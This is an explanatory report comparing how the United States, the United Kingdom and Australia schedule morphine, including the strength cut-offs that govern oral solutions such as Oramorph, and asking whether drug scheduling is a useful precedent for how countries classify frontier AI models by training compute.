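# National drug schedules for morphine as a precedent for how countries classify frontier AI models

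## What drug schedules and frontier AI categories are

Morphine is a strong painkiller extracted from the opium poppy. Because people can become dependent on it, governments place it on legal lists called schedules, whose numbers vary between countries. The United States lists it in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Schedule II* (2025), and the United Kingdom lists it in Schedule 2 of *The Misuse of Drugs Regulations 2001* (2001). Australia lists it in Schedule 8, as shown on the veterinary supplier Zebravet's product page for injectable ampoules, *Morphine Sulfate 10mg/1ml*.

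Morphine has three different schedule numbers under national drug laws. Several governments now apply special rules to the most capable AI models, and developers often release one model in many countries at once. Does the morphine case give any reason to expect that those governments will put the same model into different legal classes? Some proposals for AI regulation borrow from the US Food and Drug Administration's process for approving medicines, but no published work appears to cover what the scheduling of morphine implies for AI. Any answer is therefore an inference from the drug and AI laws themselves.

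### What a drug schedule does

Morphine acts mainly on the mu-opioid receptor in the brain and nerves and reduces the pain signals that pass between nerve cells, according to the pharmacological review *Opioid system and related ligands*. It also slows breathing. With prolonged use, patients develop tolerance, so a given dose relieves less pain, and they become physically dependent on the drug. Doctors still prescribe it. *Opioid Use in Cancer Pain Management* reports that the World Health Organization and the European Association for Palliative Care both name morphine the opioid of choice for moderate to severe cancer pain.

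Most states permit morphine but restrict it. A ban would leave patients in pain, and letting any shop sell it would probably lead to more addiction and overdoses. *Doctor or drug dealer?*, by Gallagher, Atik and colleagues, compares the drug laws of five countries and finds that all five aim to reduce misuse while preserving medical use, under United Nations treaties that begin with the Single Convention of 1961.

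A drug schedule is a numbered legal list of substances that all carry the same set of controls, so a pharmacist who finds morphine on the list knows how to store it, what records to keep and what form a prescription must take. For example, the original heading of Schedule 2 in *The Misuse of Drugs Regulations 2001* describes the drugs below it as "subject to the requirements of" ten regulations, which it lists by number.

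Moving a drug to another schedule changes those duties but not necessarily anything else. In 1998 the UK government moved flunitrazepam, a sedative that some offenders had used to drug people before sexually assaulting them, to a stricter schedule. Gallagher and colleagues note that the move tightened security rules for legitimate stocks but did not change the penalty for possession. Each schedule carries a fixed set of duties, however, so an official who wants to impose only one of them may have to impose the rest. Cannabis Law Report's *The right schedule for marijuana (among other drugs) does not yet exist* makes that complaint about American law, where the available schedules often leave regulators to choose between too much criminal punishment and too much commercial freedom.

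Schedule numbers have meaning only within one country's list. Australia's medicines regulator, the TGA, puts pharmacy medicines in Schedule 2, dangerous poisons in Schedule 7 and controlled drugs in Schedule 8. Schedule 2 therefore includes morphine in the UK but, in Australia, products that customers can buy at a pharmacy without a prescription. A higher Australian number does not always mean a more toxic substance. The Department of Health and Aged Care's *Therapeutic Goods (Poisons Standard—October 2024) Instrument 2024* (2024) rules out any "universal scale of toxicity" and has officials also weigh a substance's purpose, its potential for abuse and the need for it. Because comparing countries requires a term that does not depend on the numbering, "tier" here means a level of control, defined by the duties it imposes, whatever its name or number.

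Patients take a drug as a preparation, meaning the drug made up for use with a particular strength, form and mix of ingredients. *Cancer Pain Is Not One-Size-Fits-All* lists morphine tablets, oral liquid, suppositories and solutions for injection. A country can treat all preparations alike or separate them. An Australian entry covers preparations of any strength unless it states an exception. The British Schedule 2 covers every preparation of morphine except those in Schedule 5, a less strict tier. Where the tier depends on strength, the law sets a cut-off, which is a measured value at which a product moves from one tier to another.

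### What a frontier AI model is

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which a computer adjusts as it processes training data. Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose models of their time. In *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, Sexton (2026) counted seven in May of that year, each from a different company, and stressed that the group keeps changing as developers train better models. Morphine is the same molecule it was when Friedrich Sertürner isolated it two centuries ago, so a legislature can list it by name and leave the entry unchanged. Lawmakers who want to cover frontier models usually write a test instead, and the category includes any model that meets it.

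One reason to single out frontier models is that they are likely to be very capable across many tasks, but developers cannot reliably foresee all their uses before training or find them all afterwards, according to the legal paper *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*. In *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Maldonado says legislators worry about mass casualties or damage in the billions of dollars. Computer hacking is the most immediate example. The Economist's *America should not imprison frontier AI* called two models of 2026, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, "extraordinarily good hackers". One reason to keep the category small is that audits and reports cost money, and Maldonado objects to imposing them on developers whose models pose nothing like a catastrophic risk.

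Most of these laws classify models wholly or partly by training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers carry out to train a model. Sexton compares it to counting how many times the beads move on an abacus. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten, such as 10^25, which is a one followed by twenty-five zeros.

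The research organisation Epoch AI explains in Epoch AI's *Estimation* how to work the figure out. For the kind of model behind most chatbots, a common rule is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × units of training data × passes through the data.

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token (a word or piece of a word). Processing the token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. For example, training a hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters once on 10 trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10^11 × 10^13, or 6 × 10^24, operations.

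The other method starts from the hardware. For ImageGPT, a 2020 model, Epoch AI multiplied the reported 2,500 chip-days by the chip's top speed of 125 trillion operations a second. It assumed the chips ran at 30% of that speed, which gave a total of 8.1 × 10^21 operations.

A developer can do this calculation from its own records. Outsiders often have to guess at the inputs. For its most speculative entries, Epoch AI gives a 90% range from 31 times below the estimate to 31 times above it. For the invented model, that range would be about 2 × 10^23 to 2 × 10^26. A chemist with a sample of morphine solution can determine its strength far more precisely.

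Legislators like training compute as a measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts, and because models that use more of it tend to be more capable. Its weakness is that it measures risk only indirectly. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes compute as a proxy for capability, and capability as a proxy for risk. Better methods let developers reach the same capability with less compute. Developers can also derive a small model from a large one and keep much of its ability, and newer reasoning models do much of their computing after training, when they answer questions. For these reasons, Maldonado argues, two models with identical capabilities may fall under different rules even within one country.

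Lawmakers could test for capability directly, but only after training is finished, and good tests are hard to build. Measuring risk is harder still. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating large developers instead of classifying models. If governments did this, the closest counterpart in drug law would be a manufacturer's licence, and drug schedules would be a less useful precedent.

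### Label, cut-off and duties

Two countries can classify the same thing differently in three ways, and the consequences for the people under the rules are far apart.

The first is the label. Suppose one country calls its top tier for AI models "Category 1" and another calls its own "Class X", and both require only that the developer report serious accidents within three days. A developer with a model in both tiers has the same work to do in each country, and only the tier's name on the form differs.

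A difference in cut-offs affects only some models. If both countries keep the accident rule, but one applies it from 5 × 10^24 operations and the other from 10^25, the invented model above, at 6 × 10^24, has to meet the rule only in the first country. A model five times as large has to meet it in both, and its developer might never notice that the cut-offs differ.

Duties can differ even where names and cut-offs agree. Two countries might both use the term "frontier models" and set the cut-off at 10^25, while one requires the developer to publish a short safety summary and the other forbids release until an official has given permission. Differences in duties affect the developer more than differences in names or cut-offs.

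Labels are the easiest of these to see, so a table of schedule numbers can mislead. Gallagher and colleagues found that Australia's Schedule 8 "maps well" onto the British Schedule 2, so the two schedules differ mostly in label. The distinction between labels and duties also matters for harmonisation, which is any process that makes the rules of different countries more alike, because governments could agree on common names without changing any duties.

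### What would count as a prediction

National rules differ on most subjects, so a forecast only that countries will treat AI models differently can hardly fail and doesn't require a comparison with morphine. Maldonado writes that legal definitions of frontier models "may begin to diverge even more" over time. That may well be right, but it has no date or measure of divergence, so almost any later state of the law would be compatible with it.

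Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecasts around 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027, with about 10 in a conservative scenario and 80 in an aggressive one. Anyone can check the forecast by counting the models.

US export controls on supercomputers offer a specific analogy for AI. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of supercomputers, which it defined by how many millions of theoretical operations they could perform each second. Ordinary commercial machines soon reached that speed. The Clinton administration had to revise the threshold repeatedly, and eventually the unit of measurement itself became obsolete, as *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* recounts. This history yields the testable claim that a fixed compute threshold for AI will stop identifying the intended models as the technology improves,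 unless officials have the power to change it quickly and use that power.

The morphine case has to meet the same standard. Anyone who uses it to predict how AI classifications will differ must specify whether the difference will be in label, cut-off or duties, which models it will affect, roughly how large it will be, and what would eliminate it. One testable prediction would be that governments will impose similar duties on the most powerful models and differ mainly on weaker ones near the boundary, until they adopt a common cut-off.

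The size of the gap between two AI cut-offs is the hardest thing to infer from drug law. The strength of a morphine solution in milligrams per millilitre does not convert into arithmetic operations, so drug law gives no basis for predicting how many powers of ten will separate the cut-offs. At best it could support a ranking, such as wider gaps in duties near the boundary than at the top.

Morphine is a useful precedent only if the causes of its classification also apply to AI. If countries keep morphine in similar tiers because a treaty requires it, the morphine case gives no reason to expect similar tiers for AI where governments have no such treaty.

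## How the United States, Australia and the United Kingdom each classify morphine

A different kind of official schedules drugs in each country. In the United States it is the Attorney General, the head of federal law enforcement, and in the United Kingdom it is the Home Secretary, the minister for policing and borders. In Australia a civil servant in the federal health department decides. These officials apply different criteria and record their decisions in different kinds of legal document. All three countries nevertheless put morphine of ordinary strength just below the drugs that they keep out of normal medical use. Those drugs are in Schedule I in the United States, Schedule 1 in the UK and Schedule 9 in Australia. (The UK has a lighter tier for some weak preparations of morphine.)

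### The United States

Congress wrote the first American drug schedules in the Controlled Substances Act of 1970. The Congressional Research Service's *The Controlled Substances Act (CSA)* (2021) explains that there are five schedules and that a lower number means greater restrictions. The original lists are still in the United States Code's *Authority To Control; Standards and Schedules* (2024), where Schedule II covers "any salt, compound, derivative, or preparation of opium or opiate". That wording includes morphine without naming it, but the updated list in the Code of Federal Regulations names it.

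Officials who want to put a drug in Schedule II must normally make three findings:

- the drug has a high potential for abuse;
- it has a currently accepted medical use in the United States, possibly with severe restrictions;
- abuse of it may lead to severe psychological or physical dependence.

Schedule I, like Schedule II, requires a high potential for abuse, but its drugs have no accepted medical use and are not accepted as safe even under medical supervision. Morphine stays out of Schedule I because doctors use it. To move it down to Schedule III, officials would have to find that people are less likely to abuse it than the drugs in Schedules I and II, and that the dependence it causes is milder.

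Since 1970 the Attorney General has been able to add, move or remove drugs by making a rule, a power now delegated to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). The Attorney General can start the process, and so can the health secretary or any interested member of the public, by petition. Before controlling a new drug or freeing a listed one, the Attorney General must ask the health secretary for a scientific and medical evaluation. The law lists eight factors to consider:

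1. the drug's actual or relative potential for abuse;
2. the scientific evidence of its pharmacological effect;
3. the state of scientific knowledge about it;
4. how people have abused it in the past and how they abuse it now;
5. how widespread, long-lasting and serious that abuse is;
6. the risk to public health;
7. its potential to cause dependence;
8. whether it is an immediate precursor of a drug already on the lists.

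The health secretary's advice binds the Attorney General on scientific and medical matters. If the health secretary recommends against controlling a drug, the Attorney General may not control it. Otherwise the proposal goes through formal rulemaking, in which anyone affected has the opportunity for a hearing.

The law also lets the Attorney General act faster to avoid an imminent hazard to public safety, by putting an unlisted drug in Schedule I after 30 days' notice without waiting for the full medical evaluation. The order lasts two years, with a possible one-year extension, and no court can review it. The Attorney General can also skip the findings where a treaty already in force in 1970 requires control of a drug.

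Congress had already put morphine in Schedule II, so it did not get there through any of these procedures. The three findings describe Schedule II well, but morphine's placement there does not show how American officials would classify an unfamiliar drug.

The American schedule number determines how doctors and pharmacists must handle the drug and also forms part of the criminal law on possession and supply. The UK and Australia each use separate lists for these two purposes.

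### The United Kingdom

*Conflicting regulations on controlled drugs may expose pharmacists*, a 2021 article, explains that the United Kingdom's Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 prohibits anyone from possessing, producing, supplying, importing or exporting a controlled drug unless the Home Secretary licenses it or regulations allow it. Supplying morphine to a patient would therefore be an offence for a pharmacist, but regulation 16 of the Misuse of Drugs Regulations 2001 permits it on a valid prescription, and regulation 10 allows the patient to possess the drug.

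The UK's Misuse of Drugs Act sorts controlled drugs into Classes A, B and C, and Gallagher and colleagues note that the classes serve only to set penalties. The *Misuse of Drugs Act 1971, Schedule 2* (1971) lists morphine in Class A, which carries the heaviest penalties. Under section 2 of the *Misuse of Drugs Act 1971* (1971), the Home Secretary must consult the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs before proposing a change of class, unless the Council recommended the change. Both Houses of Parliament must then approve a draft order before the monarch formally makes it.

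Section 2 of the *Misuse of Drugs Act 1971* has no equivalent of the three American findings. Section 1 gives the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs a general duty to monitor drugs whose misuse has, or could have, "harmful effects sufficient to constitute a social problem". The Home Secretary must consult the Council but does not have to follow its advice, so British medical experts have less formal power over classification than the American health secretary.

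The 2001 Regulations divide the same drugs into five schedules according to how people must handle them in lawful use, and the Home Secretary can amend these schedules without changing the classes. (Northern Ireland has its own regulations with the same effect.) Schedule 1 is for drugs with no recognised medical use, which hardly anyone may possess without a Home Office licence. *The Misuse of Drugs Regulations 2001, Schedule 2* (2001) lists morphine along with fentanyl, methadone, cocaine and other drugs that doctors use but people often misuse.

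The headings in *The Misuse of Drugs Regulations 2001* show which duties apply to each schedule. Eleven numbered regulations now apply to Schedule 2, nine to Schedule 3, four to Schedule 4 and two to Schedule 5. Schedule 1 is the strictest but has only nine, because most of its control comes from the licence requirement, so the number of regulations is a poor measure of strictness.

British law has two lists called Schedule 2, one in the Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 and one in the Misuse of Drugs Regulations 2001, and morphine is in both. The Act's Schedule 2 contains every drug in Classes A, B and C, from heroin to mild sedatives, so being listed there shows only that a drug is controlled. People compare the Regulations' Schedule 2 with the American Schedule II. The Home Office's *Controlled drugs list* (2016) gives each drug's place under both laws.

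### Australia

The Australian government replaces its national list, the Poisons Standard, with a new edition several times a year. Expert committees consider proposed changes, but the head of the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing or a delegate makes the legal decision. Sarah Syme, an assistant secretary in the department, signed the *Therapeutic Goods (Poisons Standard—June 2025) Instrument 2025* (2025) as the head's delegate. The medicines regulator, the TGA, has since announced editions for October 2025 and February 2026.

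The list covers far more than medicines. The TGA has announced that future editions will include new entries for green tea extract and for lead in the paint that keeps barnacles off boats. Medicines are mostly in Schedules 2, 3, 4 and 8, with tighter controls at each step. Schedule 2 contains pharmacy medicines. A customer has to ask a pharmacist for a Schedule 3 medicine and needs a prescription for a Schedule 4 medicine. Schedule 8 adds special controls because of the risk of misuse and dependence. Schedules 5, 6 and 7 are mainly for household, farm and industrial chemicals. Schedule 9 contains substances that the law should prohibit outside research and teaching, and Schedule 10 contains substances too dangerous to supply for certain purposes.

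This arrangement is why Australia lists morphine in Schedule 8. If Australia removed the three chemical schedules and numbered the rest from the strictest down, as the United States does, morphine would be in Schedule 2, or in Schedule 3 if Schedule 10 stayed on the list, and its legal controls would not have to change.

Toxicity is only one factor in Australian scheduling. Officials put a medicine in Schedule 8 if it should be available but needs restrictions to reduce "abuse, misuse and physical or psychological dependence". This test is close to the American one for Schedule II, although the Australian text does not require the same three findings.

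The schedules in the Poisons Standard are recommendations to the states and territories, which give them legal force. New South Wales, the most populous state, adopts all of them, according to NSW Health's *NSW medicines, poisons and therapeutic goods legislation overview*. NSW Health has set 5 November 2026 as the date when the *Medicines, Poisons and Therapeutic Goods Act 2022* and a new Regulation will replace the state's 1966 Act and 2008 Regulation. Under the new law, fines fall into five bands, from 20 to 400 penalty units for individuals and up to 2,000 for companies.

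The new law also renamed morphine's category in New South Wales from "drug of addiction" to "Schedule 8 medicine". Morphine stayed in Schedule 8 nationally, but several of the duties changed, as NSW Health's *Legislation changes for medical practitioners* describes. For example, doctors who stock morphine used to count it every March and September, and must now count it at least every three months.

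### One list or two

Gallagher and colleagues compared the United States, the UK, Canada, New Zealand and Australia, whose legal systems all have roots in English common law. They read the statutes and regulations to find out whether each country classifies drugs once, for both crime and medicine, or separately for each. They used California and New South Wales as examples where state law mattered. The study compares legal texts, so it does not show how well pharmacists comply or whether any system reduces overdoses.

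Only the United States uses a single list. Like the UK, New South Wales has a separate criminal list, but it sets penalties by weight instead of class, using thresholds unrelated to the number in Schedule 8. For morphine, the thresholds in the study are 1 gram for a "small" quantity, 3 grams for "traffickable", 5 grams for "indictable", 250 grams for "commercial" and 1 kilogram for "large commercial". The law presumes that anyone with 3 grams or more intends to supply it unless they prove otherwise.

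The familiar comparison of Schedule II in the United States, Schedule 8 in Australia and Schedule 2 in the United Kingdom is slightly misleading, because the American schedule affects both medical use and criminal punishment, while the other two cover only lawful handling. A full comparison of American and British law would compare Schedule II with both Class A and Schedule 2 in Britain.

Gallagher and colleagues prefer two lists because they let a government judge a drug's medical value separately from its criminal misuse. Their main example is diamorphine, the medical name for heroin. The UK puts it in Class A, which carries the heaviest penalties, but also in Schedule 2, which lets doctors prescribe it for severe pain. The United States puts it in Schedule I, which bars doctors from prescribing it. They warn that under a single list, a useful medicine can end up in too strict a tier because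 of its reputation as a street drug.

The example only partly supports this argument. American law allows a drug with a high potential for abuse to go in Schedule II if it has an accepted medical use, and morphine is in that schedule. Congress could have put heroin there too in 1970 without creating another list, although having only one list may make such decisions harder.

The study found that Australia's Schedule 8 "maps well" onto the British Schedule 2 because both contain mostly opioids, along with ketamine. This finding is about which drugs are on the lists. Two lists of identical drugs could still impose different duties on the people who handle them.

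The schedules match less closely for less strictly controlled drugs. Most benzodiazepines, a family of sedatives, are in British Schedules 3 and 4 but are ordinary prescription medicines in Australia. Gallagher and colleagues call the Australian system essentially "binary", because a medicine gets either all the extra controls or none. New South Wales, however, has an intermediate group called Schedule 4D, which includes anabolic steroids. NSW Health's *Medicine Storage Standards* (2026) notes that some premises must store Schedule 4D drugs like Schedule 8 medicines. The old law had a similar group under another name.

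### What doctors and pharmacists must do

The table compares the main duties for morphine of ordinary strength. The American column gives federal law, from sections 829 and 952 of title 21 of the US Code and the DEA's regulations, but states can add stricter rules. The Australian column gives New South Wales's new law, except for imports, which the federal government controls.

| Duty | United States | United Kingdom | Australia (New South Wales) |
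|---|---|---|---|
| Prescription form | Written or electronic, signed and dated; by telephone only in an emergency | Signed and dated, with a specific dose and the total quantity in words and figures; valid for 28 days | Must meet the Regulation's requirements for Schedule 8; several strengths of morphine may share one prescription |
| Refills | Not allowed, but a doctor may issue several prescriptions at once for up to 90 days' supply | Not allowed; the government recommends no more than 30 days' supply per prescription | Allowed |
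| Storage | Locked cabinet; pharmacies may instead spread the stock among other medicines | Locked safe, cabinet or room | According to the state's Medicine Storage Standards |
| Registers | Separate records for Schedule II drugs and a stock count every two years | An entry in a register for every receipt and supply | A drug register, with a stock count every three months, or every six months in hospitals |
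| Import | Registration and a permit from the DEA | Home Office licence | Federal licence and permit |
| Destruction of stock | Two employees handle or watch the destruction, and the business records it | An authorised person must be present | In care homes, a pharmacist destroys it before a witness and records it |

Import rules differ least, since all three countries require a company to get the government's permission before bringing in morphine. The rules on destruction also share a purpose, which is to stop someone from stealing morphine and recording it as waste. They differ mainly in who can witness the destruction. An American pharmacy can use its own employees, while British law requires a person with specific authority. In New South Wales care homes, the witness is the director of nursing or, if there is none, the manager, according to NSW Health's *Legislation changes for healthcare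 settings*. For community pharmacies in the state, the old Regulation required an independent witness, according to the insurer PDL's *NSW regulatory updates*.

Of the three countries, Britain has the most specific rules for wording a morphine prescription. Community Pharmacy England's *Dispensing Factsheet* (2025) explains that a doctor cannot write "as directed" for the dose and must give the total quantity in both figures and words, such as "56 (fifty-six) tablets". Including the words makes it harder for someone to add a digit. If the doctor gives only the figure, the pharmacist can add the words after checking that the prescription is genuine.

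The pharmacist must also find out who is collecting the morphine. Under *The Misuse of Drugs Regulations 2001*, the pharmacist may ask a patient or a patient's representative for identification and may refuse to supply the drug if the answer is unsatisfactory. The register must show whether the pharmacist asked for identification and whether the person provided it. The government added this check in 2006, when it also changed the time limit for prescriptions to 28 days. Morphine stayed in Schedule 2, so Britain, like Australia, changed the duties that apply to morphine without changing its schedule number.

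Refills are the clearest difference in the table. A patient who needs the same morphine tablets for three months can get them in all three countries, but the amount of paperwork differs. In New South Wales, a doctor can write one prescription with repeats, and under the new law the patient can take each repeat to a different pharmacy. An American doctor cannot authorise a refill but can write three 30-day prescriptions on the same day, with instructions on when the pharmacy may fill the later ones. A British doctor would usually write a new prescription each month, although the 30-day limit is a recommendation that the doctor can exceed for a genuine clinical need.

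Doctors in New South Wales now need the health department's approval to prescribe morphine, oxycodone, fentanyl or hydromorphone above a combined daily dose equivalent to 100 milligrams of oral morphine. A patient who takes a 60-milligram morphine tablet twice a day is above that threshold. Exemptions include up to three days' supply for urgent pain relief, and the state has widened its exemptions for palliative care. Doctors also need approval if a patient uses injectable morphine continuously for more than three months, again with some exemptions. Neither US federal law nor the British Regulations set a comparable dose limit for morphine, though some American states have their own.

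The rules for storing and recording morphine also differ. A British pharmacy has to lock its morphine away, while an American one may place it among ordinary medicines if this makes theft harder. Federal law requires an American pharmacy to count its stock once every two years, while a doctor's practice in New South Wales has to count its morphine at least eight times in that period. The British register records each supply as it happens, so it resembles the New South Wales drug register more than the American records.

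### How much of the difference is in the label

Morphine is in Schedule II in the United States, Schedule 8 in Australia and Schedule 2 in the United Kingdom. In all three countries, this is the strictest tier for medicines in normal use. Australia's number is higher because its list also includes weed killers and paint ingredients, and because its medicine schedules run from the lightest controls to the heaviest, while the American and British schedules run from the heaviest to the lightest.

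The duties differ, but much less than one would expect from the schedule numbers. All three countries require a prescription, secure storage, special records, permission to import and controls on destruction. Of the six duties in the table, only the rule on refills differs in kind, because the United States and the UK forbid refills and New South Wales allows them. The other differences are in how often people must do something, who must witness it, or how much they must record. The dose limit in New South Wales is another substantial difference, and the schedule numbers don't show it.

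The schedule numbers are also a poor guide to which countries have similar duties. The United States and the UK share a number and both forbid refills, but their rules for storage and records differ. New South Wales is more permissive than both on refills but stricter on high doses, so its higher number does not show whether its controls are tighter or looser overall.

The United States, Australia and the United Kingdom broadly agree about how dangerous ordinary-strength morphine is, so their schedule numbers are not a precedent for governments disagreeing about the danger of the same AI model. Evidence that they might treat the same model differently would have to come from smaller differences in duties, such as those on refills and high doses, or from products near the boundary between two tiers.

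## One morphine solution under three sets of rules

Doctors often prescribe morphine as a liquid for patients who cannot easily swallow tablets, or whose pain breaks through their regular painkillers. A common strength is 10 milligrams of morphine sulfate in 5 millilitres, which is one medicine spoonful. The best-known British brand is Oramorph, which NHSBSA's *Oramorph 10mg/5ml oral solution (Glenwood GmbH)* lists in bottles of 100, 300 and 500 millilitres.

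The United States and Australia put this morphine solution in the same tier as morphine tablets and injections, but the United Kingdom puts it in Schedule 5, the least strict of its five schedules. The countries set the cut-off differently, which changes what doctors, pharmacists and patients have to do.

### The strength limits

Schedule 5 of *The Misuse of Drugs Regulations 2001* includes morphine preparations with "not more than 0.2% of morphine calculated as anhydrous morphine base". Anhydrous base is morphine alone, without the acid and water that form part of the salts in most medicines. The manufacturer must also have mixed the morphine with at least one other ingredient, so that nobody can readily extract it or recover enough to endanger health. The other ingredient can be inert, such as sugar or flavouring.

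The United Nations' *Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs* sets the same limit. Its Schedule III lists preparations that countries may control more lightly, including those with up to 0.2% morphine, also calculated as anhydrous base, with a similar condition about extraction. Article 2 exempts the listed preparations from most of the treaty's rules on import and export permits.

American law has a lower limit and a second condition that is harder to meet. A morphine preparation moves from Schedule II to the less strict Schedule III only if it contains no more than 50 milligrams of morphine base per 100 millilitres or 100 grams, according to the Drug Enforcement Administration's *Schedule III* (2017). It must also contain "one or more active, nonnarcotic ingredients in recognized therapeutic amounts". A solution with morphine as its only active ingredient therefore stays in Schedule II, however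 weak it is. A more recent copy of the rule, J. J. Keller's *Schedule III*, has the same limit and condition.

Australia has no strength limit for morphine. The entry in Schedule 8 of the October 2024 Poisons Standard, published by the Department of Health and Aged Care, is only the word "MORPHINE", so it covers every strength and every salt. Schedule 8 does contain exceptions for related drugs. Codeine is included "except when included in Schedule 4", and the entries for dihydrocodeine, ethylmorphine and pholcodine have similar wording.

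The table puts the limits in the same units. A 0.2% solution contains 0.2 grams in 100 millilitres, or 2 milligrams in each millilitre.

| Legal text | Most morphine base allowed in the lighter tier | Other ingredients | Tier for 10 mg of sulfate per 5 mL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single Convention | 0.2% (2 mg/mL) | At least one, active or inert | Schedule III, with lighter controls |
| United Kingdom | 0.2% (2 mg/mL) | At least one, active or inert | Schedule 5, the lightest |
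| United States | 0.05% (0.5 mg/mL) | At least one other active medicine | Schedule II |
| Australia | No lighter tier for morphine | Not relevant | Schedule 8 |

### From morphine sulfate to morphine base

The bottle's label gives the weight of morphine sulfate, but the British and American limits apply to morphine base. To check the solution against either limit, a pharmacist has to calculate how much of the morphine sulfate is morphine base.

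The usual salt is morphine sulfate pentahydrate. Each unit of it contains two morphine molecules, one molecule of sulfuric acid and five of water. Using their relative molecular masses, the share of morphine is

(2 × 285.3) ÷ (2 × 285.3 + 98.1 + 5 × 18.0) ≈ 0.75.

The solution contains 10 milligrams of the salt in 5 millilitres, or 200 milligrams per 100 millilitres. Multiplying by 0.75 gives 150 milligrams of base per 100 millilitres, or 0.15%. That is three-quarters of the British limit and three times the American one. The solution would also fail the American test on ingredients, since morphine is its only active medicine.

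British writers often call this product "Oramorph 0.2%", which counts the whole salt. The solution would fall within the British limit whether one counts the salt or only the base, because the rule allows up to and including 0.2%. Converting to base matters for slightly stronger liquids. A solution with 12 milligrams of sulfate per 5 millilitres would be 0.24% salt but only 0.18% base, so its strength would still allow it into Schedule 5. The British limit is about 13 milligrams of sulfate per 5 millilitres, and the American limit is about 3.

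Doubling the strength takes the liquid out of Schedule 5. NHSBSA's *Morphine hydrochloride 20mg/5ml oral solution (Special Order)* lists a made-to-order British product that is in Schedule 2. It contains a different salt, but that salt is also about three-quarters morphine, so the solution is about 0.3% base. One spoonful contains about as much morphine as two spoonfuls of the weaker liquid, but British law puts the two products at opposite ends of the range of controls for medicines in normal use.

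All three countries apply their strictest tier for ordinary medicines to solutions above 0.2% morphine. Between 0.05% and 0.2%, the UK allows a lighter tier, but the United States and Australia do not. Below 0.05%, the United States may also allow a lighter tier if the product contains a second medicine, but Australia still does not.

Ireland, like the UK, puts Oramorph in its lightest schedule, also called Schedule 5, under its own regulations of 2017. The Irish medicines regulator, HPRA, says on its page *Oramorph Oral Solution 10 mg / 5 ml* that a patient needs a prescription that "may not be renewed".

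### British and American bottles in Australia

In 2023 the drug company Mundipharma announced that it would stop selling Ordine, a morphine oral liquid, in Australia. Morphine injections and slow-release tablets remained available, but they are poor substitutes for a fast-acting liquid, which doctors use for dying patients and, in specialist care, for newborn babies.

The TGA dealt with the gap by approving foreign products under section 19A of the Therapeutic Goods Act 1989, which lets a company import and supply an unregistered medicine in place of a registered one that is unavailable or scarce. From 1 December 2023 the Pharmaceutical Benefits Scheme (PBS), which subsidises medicines, listed two imported solutions of morphine sulfate at 10 milligrams per 5 millilitres, one from Martindale Pharma in bottles of 100 and 300 millilitres and one from Hikma in bottles of 100 and 500 millilitres.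 NSW Health's safety notice for hospitals, *Changes to supply of morphine oral liquid in Australia* (2024), lists the Martindale product as coming from the United Kingdom and the Hikma product from the United States. Both contained the pentahydrate salt, so the calculation above applies to them.

In Britain, the Martindale bottle was in Schedule 5, the lightest tier, according to OpenPrescribing's *Morphine sulfate 10mg/5ml oral solution*, which reproduces the National Health Service's medicines dictionary. In the United States, the Hikma bottle belonged in Schedule II because it was above the strength limit and had no second active ingredient. In Australia, both were in Schedule 8.

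The journey changed little for the Hikma bottle except the name of its tier, but it changed the duties that applied to the Martindale bottle. British law exempts Schedule 5 preparations from its ban on exporting controlled drugs. The Office of Drug Control's *Morphine* shows that an Australian importer of morphine needs both a licence and a permit. A British pharmacy could keep the Martindale bottle on an ordinary shelf, while an Australian pharmacy had to store and account for it as a Schedule 8 drug, like any other morphine.

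Australian pharmacists therefore had to ignore the classification used in the country the bottle came from. NSW Health told hospitals to add the imported products to their drug registers and to update the stock counts in their automated dispensing cabinets. The Martindale and Hikma labels were in English, but some hospitals also received morphine drops from the Swiss company Streuli, with labels in French and German. Pharmacists who dispensed a medicine with foreign-language labels had to give the patient or carer English translations of the labelling and product information, according to the TGA's *About the supply of oral opioid products*.

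The PBS treated the British bottle, the American bottle and Ordine at 2 milligrams per millilitre as interchangeable. If a doctor had prescribed one of the three under the general listings and had not ruled out a change of brand, the pharmacist could supply another. The stronger versions of Ordine had no such substitute, so patients on them needed new prescriptions. Patients with prescriptions under the separate palliative care listings also needed new ones, because the strengths and bottle sizes did not match.

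The liquids differed in ways that mattered to patients. Martindale's contained 0.4 millilitres of alcohol and 2.25 grams of sugar in each 5-millilitre dose, while Hikma's contained no alcohol and was blue-green. NSW Health advised clinicians to consider the alcohol before giving the liquid to children, pregnant women or people with liver disease. These differences didn't affect the schedule, because the Australian entry depends only on whether the product contains morphine.

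Another company, Arrotex, took over Ordine, the original product. By early 2025 three of its four strengths were available again, and the strongest was due in May. TGA's *Morphine sulfate 2mg/mL oral solution (Hikma)* records that Hikma's approval lapsed on 27 May 2025. NSW Health's notice had given 31 July 2025 as the end date for both the Hikma and the Martindale approvals. An amendment on the Federal Register of Legislation (2025) removed the imported 2 mg/mL solution, in the two bottle sizes that Hikma supplied, from a list of subsidised medicines.

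For about a year and a half, Australia used bottles from two countries that disagreed about how strictly to control this morphine solution. It applied its own schedule at the border, without having to settle the disagreement or ask either country to change its rules.

### What the lighter British tier changes

According to Sherwood (2026), in *Oral Morphine Liquid*, the only controlled-drug rule that matters day to day for a pharmacy stocking Oramorph is that it must keep the invoices for two years. Like many ordinary medicines, the liquid still needs a prescription, but the doctor does not have to write the total quantity in words and figures, and the pharmacist does not have to lock the bottle away or enter it in a register. British law also exempts Schedule 5 preparations such as this one from its ban on possession, so someone who has a bottle without a prescription does not commit that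 offence.

A 100-millilitre bottle of morphine solution containing 200 milligrams of morphine sulfate is in Schedule 5, but a doctor who prescribes the same 200 milligrams as tablets has to follow all the rules for Schedule 2. Sherwood calls this an apparent anomaly.

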